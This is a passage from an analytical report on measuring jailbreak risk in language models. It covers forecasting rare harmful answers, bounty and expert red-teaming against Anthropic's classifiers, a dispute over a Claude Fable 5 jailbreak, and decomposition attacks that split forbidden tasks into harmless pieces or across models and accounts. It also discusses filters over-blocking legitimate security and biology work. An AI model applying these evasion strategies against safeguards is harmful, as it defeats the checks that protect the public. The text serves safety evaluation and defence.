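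Suppose the largest p is typically 0.01% among 100 queries and 0.1% among 1,000. The line then predicts about 0.6% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Someone who tried each query once in the small test would probably see no harmful answer, but the rising values of p would be a warning.

Jones and colleagues tried this on several Claude models with automatically written queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the largest p among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. That is a wide margin, but it is narrow enough to distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in a thousand. Across all their forecasts of the largest p, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the queries.

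They also found that the total risk can be high even when no single query is likely to produce a harmful answer. If 100,000 queries each have a 0.003% chance of producing one, the chance of getting at least one is about 95%. Looking only for a highly effective jailbreak would miss this risk.

Most of these tests measured the chance that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller and more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and searched them for a telling keyword. Their forecasts of the largest p in this test were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average.

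The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of query as the testers did. An attacker who invents a new jailbreak or learns from refusals violates that assumption. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast from real traffic after release, which would reveal gradual changes in what users send but give little warning of a jailbreak that works the first time someone tries it.

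## How long expert teams need against layered classifiers

Repeated attempts can succeed in two ways. Sometimes every attempt has a small chance of success, and the user has to succeed again for each new answer. Other times the user learns from many failures and develops one idea into a universal jailbreak, which then works almost every time. The per-attempt success rate p describes the first case well, but for the second, researchers more often report how many hours a skilled team needed.

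### Lottery and search

Suppose a single attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time, so each answer takes 1,000 attempts on average. Suppose also that 20,000 attempts by trial and error would produce a universal jailbreak that works 90% of the time.

| Answers wanted | Attempts by lottery | Attempts by search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 20,001 |
| 20 | 20,000 | 20,022 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 20,111 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 21,111 |

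Retrying a request until it gets past the filter takes far less effort than searching for a reusable jailbreak if the user wants one answer, but more effort if they want more than about 20. If the person who finds the jailbreak shares it, the next user can skip the 20,000 attempts it took to find.

A single value of p doesn't describe a search well, because p is close to zero before the tester finds a working jailbreak and 90% afterwards. A tester who fails 20,000 times and then uses the jailbreak 1,000 times has an average success rate of 4.3%. If the tester stops after 100 uses, the average is 0.4%, even though the filter and the effort needed to get past it are the same. Hours measure that effort better than attempts do, because they include the time spent studying refusals and planning what to try next.

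*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to focus on universal jailbreaks. Making a chemical or biological weapon takes many steps, and a novice cannot check whether the answer for each step is correct, so an occasional lucky answer is of limited use to them. A jailbreak that reliably produces detailed answers to nearly every question is much more dangerous.

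### The 2025 bounty and public challenge

Anthropic trains Constitutional Classifiers on a large set of requests and answers that a language model generates from a constitution, a written list of what to allow and what to block. In the 2025 design, one classifier checks the user's request, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 183 actively took part over two months. They tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, depending on how many of the questions it got the model to answer with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gave. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the participants spent about 4,720 hours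 (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417).

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, and nine had answers to more than six. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total. Under a stricter standard that required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report had answers to more than five questions, and no participant got more than six answered, even with several reports combined. One apparent universal jailbreak worked only because a software error let a little text through after the classifier had flagged it.

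Participants could still get harmful answers to individual questions. When Sharma and colleagues reran a random tenth of the participants' queries, Claude gave a harmful answer to about 14% of them with refusal training alone, 2% with the request classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, about 600 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one harmful answer. A patient user could easily make that many attempts, but thousands of hours of work did not produce a jailbreak for all ten questions.

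The prototype also blocked about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, which raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. On 10,000 automatically generated jailbreaks, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a classifier-guarded Claude to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants together spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

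Only about 1.2% of the participants passed every level, but one person who finds a universal jailbreak can share it with everyone else. The 3,700 hours are the whole crowd's combined effort. The winning entry came from two people, who could have spent at most 336 hours between them in seven days and probably spent much less. Their hours are more relevant to how long a capable team would need, while the crowd's total is relevant to how soon anyone will find a jailbreak.

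Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two respects. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week and did not pursue people who repeatedly set them off. But the largest advertised prize was $20,000, and a serious attacker may have a stronger motive and more than a week to work.

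### The 2026 successor

Further testing showed that attackers could get past the 2025 design by disguising a request or an answer so that it looked harmless when a classifier read it alone. Anthropic replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. This more than halved serious failures per query but cost 50% more to run.

To save compute, Anthropic put a lightweight check in front of the more demanding one. The first check can raise many false alarms without refusing harmless requests, because it only sends exchanges on for a closer look. In the final version, this check is a probe, a simple calculation on the internal activity that the model already produces as it writes. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block the exchange.

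The probe also makes different mistakes from the classifier. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the verdicts of the probe and a classifier were less correlated than those of two classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, and used less compute.

Anthropic tested four systems by paying people to attack them. It counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever a single method got a system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

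| System | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Relative computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two-stage system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The savings in computing are large and well supported. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the version it described in 2025. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the older two-classifier design refused only 0.073% in the later comparison, so most of that drop probably came from retraining and recalibration that preceded the new architecture.

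The evidence that the final system is harder to break than the two before it is much weaker, because testers found only one vulnerability in 198,000 queries. If discoveries are independent, a system no better than the two-stage system without a probe would yield one vulnerability or none in that many queries about 48% of the time, and the original design would do so about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments between tests. The results do show that the final system, the cheapest of the three to run, is not obviously weaker than the other two.

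The hours spent on each discovery are harder to interpret, since they leave out everyone who searched and found nothing. Testers found four universal jailbreaks against the original design, after an average of 27 hours each by their own account, and one against the exchange classifier after 100 hours. The single high-risk vulnerability in the final system took its finder 30 hours. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system altogether, which is a better but still very rough guide to the effort behind one discovery. With only one discovery, the average effort needed could plausibly be anything from about 300 to almost 70,000 hours.

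Nobody in the paid testing found a universal jailbreak for either two-stage system. But experts outside the programme did find some for the version without a probe, using automated tools and substantial effort. The space of possible attacks is large, so 569,000 queries without a universal jailbreak did not show that none existed.

### The British government's tests

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, employs specialists who attack AI systems and report the results to the developers. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), they had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested. But between two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to get past the safeguards against biological misuse rose roughly 40-fold, from 10 minutes to more than seven hours.

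The ten minutes covered finding and applying a weakness that was already public, while the seven hours covered inventing a new attack. Whoever first discovered the public weakness may have needed much longer than ten minutes. The 40-fold rise therefore reflects both stronger safeguards and the removal of a ready-made attack. That removal matters a great deal, because far more people can copy a published method than devise their own. The model complied with 89% of forbidden requests under the newer attack, compared with 98% under the earlier one.

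Both figures come from a single pair of models, and the institute found almost as much variation among recent systems as over time.

| Comparison | Weaker safeguards | Stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies' models, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| One model, other misuse and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| Downloadable model and well-defended hosted model | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

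The same model was about thirty times harder to break on one topic than on another. Companies often build extra classifiers for biology alone, where they can block more requests without turning away many legitimate users. Coverage was patchy even within a single category of misuse, and models sometimes answered malicious requests without a jailbreak.

More capable models were not much harder to break. In a public competition that tested agents, a model's score on difficult science questions accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who leads the institute's team of attackers, attributes the gains in resistance mainly to deliberate investment by developers. The tests gave little support to a prediction Davies had once heard, that smarter models would understand what was going on and refuse.

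*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, May 2026) reported that the team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. OpenAI gives the same figure in its safety report for GPT-5.5, released the month before. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but the institute couldn't check whether the final ones worked because the version OpenAI provided had an error.

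Expert teams needed six hours to break the safeguards in 2026 and seven in 2025, but the tests covered different topics. The 2026 test was about cybersecurity, while the 2025 test was about biology, usually the best-defended area. One model that took five hours to break on biology took only ten minutes on another kind of request. If cybersecurity was as poorly defended in 2025, six hours is a large improvement. The published tests don't cover the same topic on both models, so they can't show whether the defenses improved.

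The AI Security Institute has also automated the search for universal jailbreaks. When a computer does much of the searching, hours of expert work understate the total effort, and an attacker can replace some of the expertise with computing power. Developers can also automate the search. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time (about 80 years on a single processor) to look for universal jailbreaks before attackers could find them.

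For newer models, developers have emphasised success rates and attempts more than expert hours. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which automated attackers adjust their approach over several turns, and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of n attempts. Astra did better than earlier models, but OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers it uses in its products, so the result is weak evidence of how long a team would need against the whole system. Outside claims are also hard to compare. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 soon after its launch in June 2026, and that Anthropic replied that it was not a real one.

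### What the hours leave out

Time to attack, which Davies calls "a pretty rough metric", depends heavily on who is attacking. The institute's specialists do this work every day and can draw on two years of earlier attacks. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer to develop something like the seven-hour jailbreak. Skill also helps explain why thousands of hours of bounty work failed while a small team succeeded in an afternoon, although the systems and the standards of success also differed.

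The specialists improve along with the safeguards. If a filter becomes twice as hard to break and the team becomes twice as fast, the hours needed stay the same. A flat trend could therefore hide progress in defence, but it would still be bad news for the developer if other attackers were improving at the same pace.

Official testers also have privileges that ordinary attackers lack. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) explains that, in the tests of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, the institute could study unreleased safeguards, use model versions with some protections removed, and read the reasoning of the systems that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off account bans. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak triggered so many warnings that an ordinary user would probably have been banned before finishing.

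These privileges make the measured time shorter, possibly much shorter, than a real attacker would need, especially one who has to start again with a new account after every few dozen refusals. They still make sense in a test, because a developer wants to find weaknesses quickly and cannot assume that details of its safeguards will stay secret.

Another omission is how long a jailbreak lasts once found. The institute reported more than a dozen vulnerabilities during its work with OpenAI, and the company strengthened its safeguards after each round. The institute's US government counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found separate security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. But these were partly ordinary software flaws, which can be easier to fix than a weakness in how a classifier processes language.

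Suppose an attacker works around the clock and starts searching for a new jailbreak as soon as the developer blocks the previous one. If each search takes S hours and each jailbreak then works for L hours, the attacker has a working jailbreak for a fraction L/(S + L) of the time.

| Time to find a jailbreak | Closed after 1 hour | Closed after 1 day | Closed after 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 86% | 99% | 99.9% |
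| 7 hours | 13% | 77% | 96% |
| 100 hours | 1% | 19% | 63% |

A 40-fold rise in search time, from ten minutes to seven hours, matters little if the jailbreak then works for a week, but a lot if the developer blocks it within an hour. A fast response can therefore help as much as a stronger filter, but the developer has to notice the jailbreak first. The institute reports the jailbreaks it finds, and bounty hunters have a financial reason to report theirs. A criminal who keeps a jailbreak private and uses it sparingly may be able to use it for months. Developers of downloadable models cannot block a jailbreak in copies that people already have, because they cannot change those copies.

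Anthropic has proposed a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that separately scores how far a jailbreak extends what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort and skill it takes to turn into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. A method that takes months of specialist work to discover scores zero on that last measure, but it gets the highest score once it is public, because other attackers no longer need to repeat the work.

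## Claude Fable 5 and the price of a stricter filter

Anthropic drafted that scale after a dispute over a single jailbreak took its most capable public model, Claude Fable 5, off the market for nearly three weeks. The company brought the model back with a stricter filter, which also blocked harmless work more often. The new filter's published block rate is over 99%, but that figure doesn't measure how well the filter works against someone who keeps trying.

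### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend important software. Anyone could use Fable 5. When classifiers flagged a request to Fable 5 as being about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback and reported at launch that it happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In Anthropic's tests, its automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8.

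Two days after the release, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told government officials that its researchers had got past the safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On 12 June the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

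The government restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier aimed at the technique in Amazon's report. According to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

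### Jailbreak or routine defence

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source close to Anthropic said the company got 90 minutes' notice and no details of the threat.

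The officials' worry was reasonable because only the safeguards kept the public from Mythos 5's hacking abilities, and outsiders had found a gap in them within two days. One official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached the same level, so a similar gap elsewhere would matter less. Nolan also relays a report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the jailbreak, but the evidence is unclear, and Anthropic said officials never raised this suspicion.

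Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the finding as a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor, previously known flaws. The company later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws. All eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit.

Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that Fable 5 refused to review code for security problems but helped when the researchers presented the work as ordinary repair. They then turned its output into tests of the repairs, doing several steps by hand. Moussouris considers this the daily work of defenders and argues that nobody could block it without making the model worse at defence.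 The programmer Willison (2026) agreed that security flaws are the most important bugs for a coding model to fix. SC Media reported that more than 100 security specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

Both descriptions can be accurate, because a test of whether a repair works often has to trigger the flaw, and an attacker can start from the same few lines of code. Anthropic's comparison with other models is good evidence that this output added little danger. But the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and code in which they had planted flaws, so the comparison doesn't show what the technique would have found in unexamined software, where a stronger model's advantage would matter most.

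### What 99% means for someone who repeats

Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. If the rate were exactly 99% and testers sent 1,000 versions of the request 100 times each, about 1,000 of the 100,000 requests would get through. That total would be the same whether the misses were random or always fell on the same wordings.

| | Misses are chance | Misses are fixed wordings |
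|---|---|---|
| Wordings that get through at least once | about 634 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 |
| Success within 100 attempts, same wording each time | 63% | 1% |
| Success within 100 attempts, new wording each time | 63% | 63% |
| Chance that a successful wording works again | 1% | 100% |

If the filter misses requests at random, a user can eventually get past it by repeating the same request. If it always misses certain wordings, repeating a blocked wording won't help, but a user who finds one it misses can use it every time until Anthropic fixes the filter.

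The published figure does not settle which case applies, and the truth is probably a mixture. A classifier normally gives the same verdict on the same text, which points to fixed misses. But Anthropic's classifiers also check what the model writes, and the model's answers vary from run to run, so a borderline request could pass on some attempts and fail on others. The published figure is also only a lower bound. If the true rate is 99.9%, 100 independent attempts give a 9.5% chance of success, compared with 63% at a rate of 99%.

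Getting past the filter may not help an attacker much either. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases, the model may give too little information to be useful for an attack. When the filter blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and it is one of the models that could find the flaws described in Amazon's report. For those flaws, someone who made 100 attempts to reach Fable 5 might learn little more than Opus 4.8 would have told them on the first.

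A more serious limitation is that the 99% covers only one technique. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that the classifier recognises a kind of request and leaves the model's ability intact, so it doesn't stop techniques that nobody has reported yet. 0DIN, a security company that catalogues jailbreaks, claims that eleven of them worked on Fable 5 within hours of its release, but it has a commercial interest in high counts, and the count doesn't measure how harmful the answers were. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests. It found that fixed disguises almost always failed and that most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapt over repeated attempts.

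### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's filter to block many requests that are probably harmless, and it calls this extra blocking a safety margin. If the filter blocked only what Anthropic considers dangerous, a slight disguise could get a harmful request past it. With the margin, the same disguise gets the user only an answer that Anthropic would have been fairly content to give. The margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

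The margin is the basis on which Anthropic distinguishes two lesser kinds of jailbreak from universal ones:

- A minor jailbreak gets answers from inside the margin, or sometimes slightly beyond it, but none of the core harmful behaviour.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behaviour.

Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor. If that is right, the success rate per attempt depends on what the user requests. It could be several percent for requests inside the margin and close to zero for ransomware, so a count of successful jailbreaks that combines the two is hard to interpret.

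The margin works less well where harm doesn't depend on the request. Anthropic treats finding vulnerabilities as low-risk if other widely available models could find them too, and as high-risk otherwise. But two users can send identical requests about different programs, one with an obvious flaw and one with a flaw that only Fable 5 could discover. The classifier cannot easily tell these cases apart before the model has looked for the flaws. Anthropic can block both requests and frustrate defenders, or allow both and accept some risk.

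### A severity score that counts retries

The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors add up a jailbreak's scores on the four criteria to get a level. They may raise the level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they may not lower it.

Retries count towards ease of weaponisation, the criterion for how much effort and skill a jailbreak takes. A jailbreak scores low if it needs skilled prompting and many retries, and high if it works on the first or second attempt. This is sensible when a person types each attempt, because the criterion is meant to measure human effort. But a program can send 100 attempts with hardly more effort than one, so an assessor who gives a low score just because the success rate is low would underrate any jailbreak that attackers can automate.

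This criterion is also scored for an attacker who already knows the technique. If someone fails 5,000 times before finding a wording that the filter always misses, those failures make the jailbreak harder to discover but no harder to use.

The scale would not have resolved the dispute in June. If a technique adds no capability, the scoring stops at level 0, and according to Anthropic, Amazon's technique gave an attacker nothing that other models could not. The government believed the technique did add capability, so the two sides would have disagreed on the first criterion and never reached the question of retries.

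Capability gain also depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it then would have been severe, but one that did so today would score zero, because every scanner detects it. This makes sense, but it also means that if one company releases a capable model with a weak filter, jailbreaks of everyone else's models are rated less severe.

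*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a different set of four criteria: how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, whether it works in long tasks as well as single questions, how dangerous the results are, and how many people could obtain or reproduce it. None of them concerns retries. CNAS also wants government agencies to reproduce each reported jailbreak and assess its severity themselves. That would be slower than letting developers score their own products, but it could provide the shared assessment that the officials and the company lacked in June.

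### The cost in harmless requests

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure for the increase. Moussouris was wrong that nobody could block the technique, at least in the form Amazon reported, but she was right in predicting that a fix would weaken the model for defenders.

As with the Great Firewall, when harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocks are harmless. Suppose users send 10 million requests and 1 in 10,000 is harmful. Suppose also that the filter catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

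- There are 1,000 harmful requests, and the filter catches 990.
- There are 9,999,000 harmless requests, and it flags 99,990.
- It flags 100,980 requests in all, of which 990, or about 1%, are harmful.

A flag alone is therefore very weak evidence that a user means harm. The next table compares filters on the same 10 million requests.

| Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful share of all flagged |
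|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 10 | about 100,000 | 1.0% |
| 99.9% | 2% | 1 | about 200,000 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 0.15% | 10 | about 15,000 | 6.2% |
| 99% | 0.05% | 10 | about 5,000 | 16.5% |

Moving from the first row to the second blocks nine more harmful requests and about 100,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 11,000 harmless requests for each harmful one. An attacker whose tries are independent then needs about ten times as many attempts to get through. Many people would accept that tradeoff if the harm is a biological weapon, but few would if it is a list of flaws that a free model could also find.

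Repetition affects honest users too. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests at random, a programmer who sends 100 requests in a day has a 63% chance of at least one block, the same as the attacker's chance of at least one success. In practice, false positives cluster on certain topics, so the filter blocks some people constantly while others never notice it.

The launch figure of under 5% of sessions doesn't show this clustering because it is an average over all users, most of whom don't work in security. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK said legitimate security requests triggered fallbacks far more than 5% of the time, including requests that used the standard vocabulary of defensive work. After Fable 5 returned in July, some users complained that it blocked basic biology questions and restricted coding more than before, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

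### The August loosening

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The original filter was broad because the company's tests suggested that the model could significantly help a would-be weapon maker. Waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The broad filter stopped people from asking about their own lab results. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

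To narrow the filter, Anthropic rewrote the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, described harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now mostly get through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a less capable model, so Fable 5 remains of little use to professional biologists and drug developers.

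If Anthropic judged the change correctly, it was willing to answer at least 85% of the biology requests that the old filter blocked in those tests. The same proportional cut would move the illustration's filter from the first row of the table to the third, where it blocks about 15,000 harmless requests instead of 100,000. That row assumes the filter still catches 99% of harmful requests. Anthropic said only that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research. It published no miss rates for the old and new versions, so any loss of protection is unknown.

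Anthropic relaxed its cybersecurity filter in September, when it released Fable 5.1. Some users could expect roughly 60% fewer interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Joseph Perla, who runs a company that directs requests to different AI models, told Axios that customers had wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interruptions. Anthropic still kept a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the new model is better at hacking, but it reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Both are possible if the classifier has become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, so that it interrupts honest users less often without becoming easier to get past.

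## Whether a per-query filter can limit total leakage

Even a filter that judges every single query correctly can let forbidden information out in harmless pieces. Computer scientists encountered this problem in databases in the 1970s, and several have now worked out how it applies to language models. Limiting what each answer reveals limits the total only if the number of answers is also limited, counting the answers given to all users who share them with each other.

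### Harmless parts of a forbidden whole

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) treats a filter as a rule that classifies every possible text as permitted or forbidden and replaces forbidden text with a refusal. It calls requests "mosaic prompts" when their answers are each permitted but combine into something forbidden. Its example is ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Encrypting a file is an ordinary task, and the program's other functions can be too. If a user requests each function in a new conversation, the filter checks only one function at a time.

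In the worst case Glukhov and colleagues describe, the filter permits only two different answers. The user treats one as 0 and the other as 1, and has the model spell out a forbidden text one bit per conversation. A 10-kilobyte program would take about 80,000 conversations. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the models of 2023 would have struggled to do this, and a filter on requests could refuse the instructions that set up this code. But the example shows that changing which answers are permitted can't solve the problem unless the model may give only one answer to everything.

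The same paper argues that no filter can reliably judge texts by their meaning. One argument uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no general procedure can tell from a program's text whether the program behaves in a given way. Real computers have finite memory, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, but detecting malicious software is hard in practice too. The other argument is that if an encrypted forbidden text counts as forbidden, and the filter doesn't know which codes the user can read, then any text might be a forbidden one in disguise. The filter would have to allow everything or nothing. These arguments rule out only a perfect filter, so an imperfect one could still be useful.

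Mosaic prompts have a practical limit, because the user has to know which pieces to request and how they fit together. For example, a user can assemble any text from a model that will write single letters, but only if the user already knows the text.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how often a user can complete a refused task by splitting it up. It used 491 invented programming tasks, each with an unauthorised purpose that two commercial models refused to serve. A smaller model without refusal training divided each task into requests for separate functions, and a commercial service received each request once, on its own. For 262 tasks, or 53%, every function worked and so did the assembled program. The other tasks failed because some of the code didn't work. A persistent user might do better by retrying, but tasks in chemistry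 or biology may not divide as neatly as programs divide into functions.

The pieces can come from different companies' models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, paired a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that mostly doesn't. The capable model did the difficult, harmless part of a task and the weaker model did the easy, harmful part. To produce code with a deliberate security flaw, for example, the capable model wrote secure code and the weaker one added the flaw. The table shows the share of tasks that succeeded. Each model was also tested alone in two ways, once with the whole task in a single request and once with the task split into parts, and the table shows the better result.

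| Task and models | Weaker model alone | Capable model alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed code: Llama 2 70B, Claude 3 Opus | 3.3% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Flawed code: Mistral 7B, Claude 3 Opus | 24.3% | 0% | 49.7% |
| Flawed code: Mixtral 8x7B, Claude 3 Opus | 25.3% | 0% | 31.3% |
| Hacking scripts: Mixtral 8x7B, Claude 3 Opus | 10.8% | 1.5% | 21.5% |
| Explicit images in unlikely settings: Stable Diffusion 1.5, DALL-E 3 | 2% | 0% | 30% |

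Splitting a task gained little when one model had to do every part, so most of the improvement came from combining two models. The improvement was largest where the weaker model could do almost nothing alone, and was only 6 percentage points for Mixtral on flawed code. The exact rates are uncertain, because one language model wrote the programming tasks and another graded the code, and the models are now old. But better classifiers would not remove the difficulty the experiment exposes, because the user can do the harmful step on a privately run model, and the company that supplied the difficult part never receives a harmful request it could refuse.

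### Measuring what an asker learns

If every answer is acceptable, counting unacceptable answers will not reveal the problem. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, therefore measure how far a set of answers changes what the asker believes. Let p₀ be the probability that the asker gives to the correct forbidden answer beforehand, and p₁ the probability afterwards. The leakage is

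p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀).

With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. If the asker's confidence rises from 10% to 90%, the leakage is 0.9 × log₂ 9, or about 2.9 bits. If it rises from 0.1% to 0.9%, the ratio is the same but the leakage is only 0.03 bits, because the asker still has almost no confidence in the answer. Only belief in forbidden truths counts, since someone who becomes certain of a *wrong* answer has gained nothing forbidden. The single letters leak nothing by this measure, because they tell the asker nothing new.

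Glukhov and colleagues tested the measure on WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for knowledge about weapons. They chose 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions that a safety classifier flagged as unsafe, and had a small model try to answer them with help from a larger one, Llama 3.1 70B, behind the same classifier. The small model either asked six harmless-looking questions and combined the answers, or used PAIR, an automated jailbreak that keeps rewording a request.

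| Small model and subject | Leakage: splitting | Leakage: jailbreak | Flags per attack: splitting | Flags per attack: jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, biology | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 1.15 |
| Mistral 7B, chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 2.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, biology | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.58 |

Splitting leaked more in all four comparisons, although the difference for Mistral in chemistry could easily be due to chance. It also set off the classifier much less often. But choosing one of four options is far easier than making a weapon, and a blind guesser needs only two bits of information to be certain of the right one. The test shows that harmless questions can leak forbidden facts, but it provides little evidence of how much they would help with a real project.

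### From one answer to many

Let ε be the most any single answer can leak. In the simplest case, n answers leak at most nε. A filter that checks one query at a time can keep ε small, but it doesn't limit n.

Suppose the forbidden answer is one of 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) equally likely possibilities. An asker who starts with no idea which is correct must learn log₂(2^40) = 40 bits to be certain. If the filter lets each answer reveal at most half a bit, the asker needs at least 80 answers. A limit of 20 queries per account keeps any single account below that number, and the next table shows what happens when several accounts pool their answers.

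| Accounts sharing answers | Queries in total | Most they can learn | Possibilities left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 bits | about 1.1 billion |
| 2 | 40 | 20 bits | about 1 million |
| 3 | 60 | 30 bits | 1,024 |
| 4 | 80 | 40 bits | 1 |

A limit on total leakage has to cover everyone who shares answers. If 1,000 such people can each send 100 queries, the filter must keep the leakage from each answer below 0.0004 bits to keep the total under 40 bits. A yes or no answer to a well-chosen question can reveal a full bit, 2,500 times as much. To stay under that cap, the filter would have to refuse almost any informative answer near the forbidden subject.

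The 80 queries are a minimum. Real users will usually need more, because some answers will overlap with earlier ones and others will be irrelevant.

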